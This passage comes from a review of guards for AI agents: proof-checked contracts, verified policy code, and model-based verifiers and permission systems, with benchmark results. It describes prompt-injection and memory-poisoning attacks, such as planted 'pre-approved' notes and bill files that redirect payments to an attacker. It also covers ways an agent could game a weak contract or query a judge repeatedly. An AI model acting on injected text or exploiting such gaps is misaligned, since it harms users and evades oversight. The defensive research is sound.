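The records are accurate only if the Airlock notes each spending limit before sending the payment instruction, because a charge can arrive before the receipt, and only if the payment provider never charges more than the limit. The parties can verify the Airlock's code, but they have to rely on tests and promises for the provider. Similarly, an authentic hotel confirmation shows who sent it, but the hotel may still give the room away.

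Isolation matters because an agent that could also pay directly might do so at any moment. If the tool models included those payments, the agent couldn't prove any call safe, because every call could end with the budget exceeded. If the models left them out, the agent could prove its calls safe and still overspend. An agent could safely keep some direct access, though, if the models covered everything it might do with that access and the clauses still held. Even an isolated agent can leak information if its model runs on another company's servers, since that company receives everything the agent sees.

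The first assumption failed in July 2026, when Lean's checker accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the false proof exploited a bug, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after someone reported it. A week-old version of a second, independent checker also accepted the proof, because of a different bug. Paulson (2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own checker.

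*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close human supervision, so the remaining sources of error are mainly the compiler and the software that runs the checker. If the Airlock requires several checkers to agree, only one of them needs to be sound.

### What researchers have proved and tested

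Ciliberto and colleagues have published their framework's definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean. The proofs are good evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but they can't establish that a payment provider respects its limits.

The paper reports no test with working agents, and its travel session is an illustration. It suggests measuring whether agents find proofs in time, what the whole system costs and how much useful work it completes. It also suggests counting refusals, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything. The framework so far covers only one agent under one contract.

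Tagliabue and Greco (2025) tried a related idea in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*. They built a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines, subject to correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code.

### Proving the policy once

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to the gate's own code before deployment, so the agent never has to prove anything:

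1. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python function that allows or refuses an action. It also writes preconditions and postconditions for the function.
2. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses plausible answers if no user is available.
3. A language model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If this fails, the error goes back for another revision.
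5. While the agent works, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. The function then gives its verdict.

For the shop, the function might take the customer's ID, the owner's ID and the order's status. Its postcondition could be that whenever it returns "allow", the two IDs match and the status is "delivered". Nagini would try to prove this for all possible arguments, so it would catch a forgotten branch that let undelivered orders through. But language models write both the function and its conditions from the same request. If both omit the rule about payment methods, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check the conditions by hand.

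They tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in four ways, including malicious instructions in tool outputs and false entries in an agent's memory. They compared it with a guardrail, a language model that received the same information and judged each action directly. The table averages the results over the four kinds of attack:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
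|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

Three of these averages are four to six points higher than the ones the paper prints, which don't match its own figures for the separate attacks.

Both defences cut successful attacks to zero with all four models, so stopping these attacks didn't require verified code. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the formal verification step.

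VeriGuard's advantage is that its agents completed more tasks, but this may have little to do with the policy code. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of tasks completed depended heavily on what VeriGuard did after finding a violation:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
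| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

When VeriGuard only stopped the call, its agent completed about as many tasks as with the guardrail.

On a test of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made no mistakes. On a test of rules for web agents, it caught at least 99% of violations, but between 5% and 9% of its refusals were wrong. When both used GPT-4o, a rival system that relies on a language model for its checks was more accurate on the web test, at 98.4% against VeriGuard's 95.1%.

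### The arguments that the policy receives

VeriGuard's proof covers only what the function does with its arguments, and a language model supplies those arguments. An example in the researchers' own prompt shows the risk. The instruction is to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", and the model should return two addresses, the second being dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the instruction. A function that allows only company addresses would then check this invented address, while the email tool might use a different one.

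A refund function would have the same weakness as the airline cancellation tool that Hong and colleagues tested, because the model could enter the owner's ID as the customer's ID. Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model to read the facts because an agent's data may have no fixed structure. Ordinary code could do this instead when the facts are in a database or the trace.

The two approaches divide the work differently:

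| | Proof-Carrying Contracts | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the proving | The agent or a program that helps it, before every call | Nagini, once before deployment |
| What the proof covers | This call keeps the clauses true in every state the models allow | The policy function meets its preconditions and postconditions |
| What the user must trust | The checker, the Airlock, the tool models, the records, the isolation and the clauses | Nagini, the conditions, the model that fills in the arguments, and the gate around the tools |
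| Which rules it can express | Any precise statement about the state, including ones no program can always decide | Rules that a Python function can compute, with conditions that Nagini can handle |
| Evidence | Proofs in Lean, no test with working agents | Tests on three benchmarks |

A program can decide in milliseconds whether a refund follows the shop's rules, so verifying the gate's code once takes less work than proving each call separately and gives the same assurance, provided the gate's code supplies the arguments. A separate proof for each call makes more sense when the agent submits something complicated, such as a script, or when two companies need terms that neither can break.

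### Cheaper proofs and unchanged specifications

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI systems wrote a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) discusses the machine-checked proofs they wrote that year of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Proving that a booking fits a budget is trivial by comparison, so finding proofs is much less of an obstacle than it was.

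A checked proof establishes only that its conclusion follows from its definitions, which can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistaken assumption can also make a false statement provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalize the claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion can be proved from an impossible assumption. The paper also cites an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

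Tool models have the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model the database Etcd. Claude reproduced a textbook description of the algorithm that Etcd uses, and this model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. An Airlock with such a model would accept valid proofs about the model that may not hold for the real tool.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. A contract is easier to clarify in one respect, because the people who wrote it can answer questions about what they meant.

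In another respect it is harder. A wrong definition in mathematics often makes the theorem false, so finding a proof is evidence that the statement is right. Xena calls this by far the strongest evidence that the formal classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. But omitting a clause from a contract makes a proof easier to find, because the agent has less to prove. If the travel contract required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could prove that every booking was allowed and collect its fee for a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having another agent search for such outcomes and show them to the parties before anyone signs, much as Monty asks users about cases where two readings of a rule differ.

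## How have formal checks been combined with a model's judgement?

The travel contract in the last section allowed a booking only if the hotel had a rating of at least 7. A program can compare a number with 7, but no formula produces the rating, so it has to come from a judgement of the photos and reviews. In LLM-Modulo, a model proposed plans and critics, most of them formal, checked them. Other designs let a model judge single conditions, work through a checklist, write the permissions for a request, or set a plan that code then enforces.

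### One condition inside a formal rule

Ciliberto and colleagues leave the rating to an appointed expert. Before signing, the family and the travel agency agree on a procedure, such as a particular model with a particular prompt. It then works like this:

1. The agent asks for a rating of a hotel.
2. The expert reads the photos and reviews and returns a number.
3. The Airlock records the number, which counts as the truth for the rest of the contract.
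4. When the agent tries to book, its proof can use the recorded number as a fact.

Recording the expert's verdict keeps it consistent and prevents an agent from cheating by asking again until it gets a passing rating. Suppose the expert wrongly rates an unsuitable hotel 7 or higher in one of every five attempts. If the attempts were independent, an agent that could ask up to five times would get a passing rating 67% of the time. With a recorded verdict, it would get one 20% of the time.

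A consistent verdict can still be wrong, and recording it makes the mistake permanent, because every later booking at that hotel will have a valid proof. The agent can also ask about other hotels. If it tries ten unsuitable ones, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass, and one is enough for an agent that earns commissions. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a hotel could write its description to get a good rating. They suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile examples before signing, fixing what evidence it receives, and stating when new evidence reopens a verdict.

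Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, combine many such judgements and allow for some rules being wrong. Their system guards agents that operate websites. GPT-4o first turns policy documents into temporal-logic rules and splits vague conditions into statements that are either true or false. The system groups the rules by the action they restrict, then handles each action in four steps:

1. It retrieves the rules for that action.
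2. It plans how to settle each statement, for example by searching the history, asking a small model a yes-or-no question or calling a content-moderation service.
3. Code checks which rules the action would break, given those answers.
4. A formula weighs the rules and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

The system learns the weights from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues use them because some extracted rules are inaccurate or less important, and treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. The formula compares two situations that differ only in whether the agent acts. The probability of each is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies, and the action counts as safe if

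P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

The user chooses ε. Rules of the form "refund only if the order was delivered" all hold when the agent does nothing. If a refund would break such rules with a total weight of v, the difference is therefore −tanh(v/2). With ε = −0.5, the verdicts would be:

| Rules the refund would break | v | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | safe |
| One of weight 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.24 | safe |
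| Three of weight 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.64 | unsafe |
| One of weight 3 | 3 | −0.91 | unsafe |

In the second row, the guard detects a violation but allows the refund. Agent-C would block that refund. Setting ε to 0 would block every violation of these rules, but the false alarms would return.

On its developers' own benchmark of attacked web agents, ShieldAgent classified 91% of runs correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. When GPT-4o judged each rule separately and a run was flagged for any violation, it classified 82% correctly and wrongly flagged 17% of safe runs. ShieldAgent took about 32 seconds per run, less than half as long as GPT-4o took.

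Chen and colleagues also had it give feedback to a working agent. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 47% to 65% on shopping sites and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for managing code.

### A checklist for every change

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves the whole decision to a model but makes it answer a checklist item by item. Models first turn the written policy into a checklist for each tool that changes data. For refunds, the items might include "a lookup returned the customer's account" and "the customer agreed after seeing the details".

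Before each change, a second model, the verifier, receives the proposed call, the checklist, the original policy and the conversation. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also gives the agent a next step, such as asking for confirmation.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which compiles the policy into ordinary code that can't see the conversation. The table shows the share of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts:

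| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard added 15 successes across the three agents, and in 13 of them the correct response was to refuse the customer's request. It was much better at stopping forbidden changes than at helping agents complete permitted ones. With GPT-5.4, the only model tested on the shop and telecom tasks, it added one success in each domain, out of 114 tasks.

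Yu and colleagues rebuilt this kind of verifier to compare it with NOMOS, their own compiled gate. Airline conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with the verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the gate. The verifier also needed 347 extra model calls over 250 runs. Task success didn't differ significantly between the two.

The result depended heavily on the verifier's model. With a small local model as verifier, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the compiled gate and 20% with no gate. This matters to companies that may need a local verifier because they can't send their customers' conversations to an outside provider.

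### Permissions written for each request

A model can also write narrow rules for one request and leave their enforcement to code. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model reads the user's request and lists the permitted calls, with limits on their arguments.
2. Code compares each proposed call with the list and blocks any call that no entry permits.
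3. After a tool returns a result, a model can propose a new list, for example because the agent has learned whom to message.
4. The solver Z3 checks whether the new list permits any call that the old one didn't. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

A change to the list of permitted calls is automatic only if the old list already permitted every call that the new one permits. Suppose a list permits a refund of up to $54 to Ana's Visa card. Lowering the limit to $34 is automatic. Replacing the Visa card with a gift card needs approval, because the old list did not permit refunds to a gift card. The permissions therefore cannot expand between approvals, whatever the model reads. On AgentDojo, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

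The main experiments approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so they didn't test this protection. The attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, so the benefit came from the permissions the model chose. The rate was 2.5% when the first list was frozen, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first list and every expansion.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in tool results could cause Progent's updates to relax its limits. Z3 detects such a change, but this helps only if the approver rejects the change.

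Progent assumes that the user's request is honest. This suits a personal assistant better than a shop, where the customer may be the attacker. If a stranger claiming to be Ben asks for a refund of Ben's order, even the narrowest list of permitted actions that fits the request will include that refund. Progent also accepts fixed rules that no request can override, and a shop would have to include its refund policy among those rules.

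### When the request doesn't name the payee

Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, powered the agents, wrote Progent's permissions, and compiled a written banking policy into the three rules that NOMOS enforced.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
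| Progent, automatic permissions | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The researchers were testing a competitor to their own system, and they had written the banking policy. They could reproduce only the automatic version of Progent, and a stronger model might have written better permissions. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the eight-point difference without attacks could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference under attack is too large for that.

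Of the 16 successful attacks on Progent, 12 exploited two requests, one to pay the bill in a file named "bill-december-2023.txt" and the other to pay a bill like last month's. Neither request names an account, so a list based on the request can't restrict the payee, and the attacker's account number is accepted. The other four exploited requests to refund someone whose account appeared only in the transaction history.

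NOMOS's rule limits payments to people the user has named or who appear in the transaction history, regardless of how the user phrases the request. It blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in these tasks, but also the legitimate payment for the December bill.

The 0.0% also leaves out some harm. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, malicious instructions led the agent to pay someone in the transaction history instead of the attacker. NOMOS allowed these payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks.

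### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives a whole plan from the user's request. A model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. For the December bill, it might look like this:

```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payee, amount = extract(bill)
send_money(payee, amount)
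```

Here `extract` is a call to a second model, which reads the file but can't use tools. Malicious text in the file can't add a fourth line to the program, but it could make the second model return the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from. The label on `payee` shows that the value came from the file, so a rule for `send_money` can refuse the payment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes such checks on data as more resilient to new attacks than matching suspicious phrases.

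A fixed plan works badly when the data determines the steps. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email requests. Nobody can list those steps before reading the email. Progent can add the necessary permissions later if someone approves them.

According to Yu and colleagues, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its best-known configuration and 84% without CaMeL, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model. Developers also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises its use of Python because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove before a run that private data can't leak.

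### What should the judge read?

A judge has to read the conversation to decide whether a customer consented, but an attacker can also write in that conversation. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed the messages between customer and agent from the verifier's input. The agent then completed none of the 104 runs that required a change, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the messages. Without those messages, the verifier cannot distinguish a booking the customer clearly agreed to from one the agent made without asking.

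They also tried to mislead the verifier on the 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse. The table shows how many tasks the agent handled correctly in all four attempts:

| False information | No guard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 |
| User claims that a supervisor approved the request | 18 | 21 |
| User claims that someone has already verified their identity | 17 | 23 |
| Tool results contain a note saying "pre-approved" | 16 | 22 |

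PolicyGuard performed slightly worse under each attack but remained better than no guard. In the last row, the agent made two changes despite the verifier, and neither followed the planted note. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested the same kind of verifier on a different set of hostile conversations, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. With the verifier, the failure rate fell only from 28.2% to 25.3%, which could be chance with about 150 conversations. The score on benign requests also fell, from 92.6% to 84.8%.

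A separate judge may help even if it runs on the same model. GPT-5.4 completed 46% of the airline tasks in all four attempts without a review, 50% when it reviewed its own proposed changes, and 58% when a separate verifier reviewed them using the same policy and checklist. The two kinds of review differed by four tasks.

A designer can also limit which decisions outside text can influence. Progent first has a model decide whether the agent's permissions might need to change, without showing it the latest tool result. A model reads the result and proposes new permissions only if the answer is yes. A malicious email can therefore influence the proposed permissions but not the decision to reconsider them. When Shi and colleagues planted instructions telling the model to permit more tools, and approved every expansion, attacks succeeded only marginally more often.

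### When should a person decide?

A judge sometimes lacks the evidence for a clear answer, and refusing whenever there is doubt can reduce task success. In a strict version of PolicyGuard, a single unmet item blocked the call, and the verifier received only the checklist, not the original policy, which could show which items didn't apply. This version blocked 60% of proposed changes, compared with 44% for the normal version, and success on tasks that required a change fell from 44% to 29%. ShieldAgent outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", though a developer could send cases with scores near the threshold to a person.

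As with the parent who approves a hotel, a gate can check that a manager approved a goodwill refund without judging whether the refund is reasonable. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that requires three things before a sensitive change:

- permission for that exact effect from a trusted part of the application
- an independent review of the content
- a fresh confirmation that works only once

Under such a rule, approval of a $34 refund to Ana's Visa card would not cover $54, a different card or a second refund.

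How much this protects the shop depends on what the approver sees. If the approval request mentions only `send_money`, a person who wants a bill paid will probably agree. If it also shows the amount and account number, and says that the account number appears only in the bill, the person has a reason to check. Progent's result of zero successful attacks assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address, which is more care than many users take.

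It also matters how a program combines a model's verdict with the formal rules. Suppose the shop's code checks identification, ownership, delivery and payment method, and a model judges whether the customer's complaint is plausible. There are two ways to combine them:

allow = code AND model

allow = code OR model

If both the code and the model must allow a refund (AND), the model can only add refusals. An attacker who fools the model still can't get a refund that the code blocks, but the model may refuse some customers who deserve one. If either is enough to allow a refund (OR), the model can grant exceptions, such as a refund for a parcel that the courier lost. This prevents some wrongful refusals, but anyone who persuades the model can get a refund that the rules forbid. A person's approval is most useful for these exceptions, since they should be rare and no rule protects the shop if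 the model is wrong.
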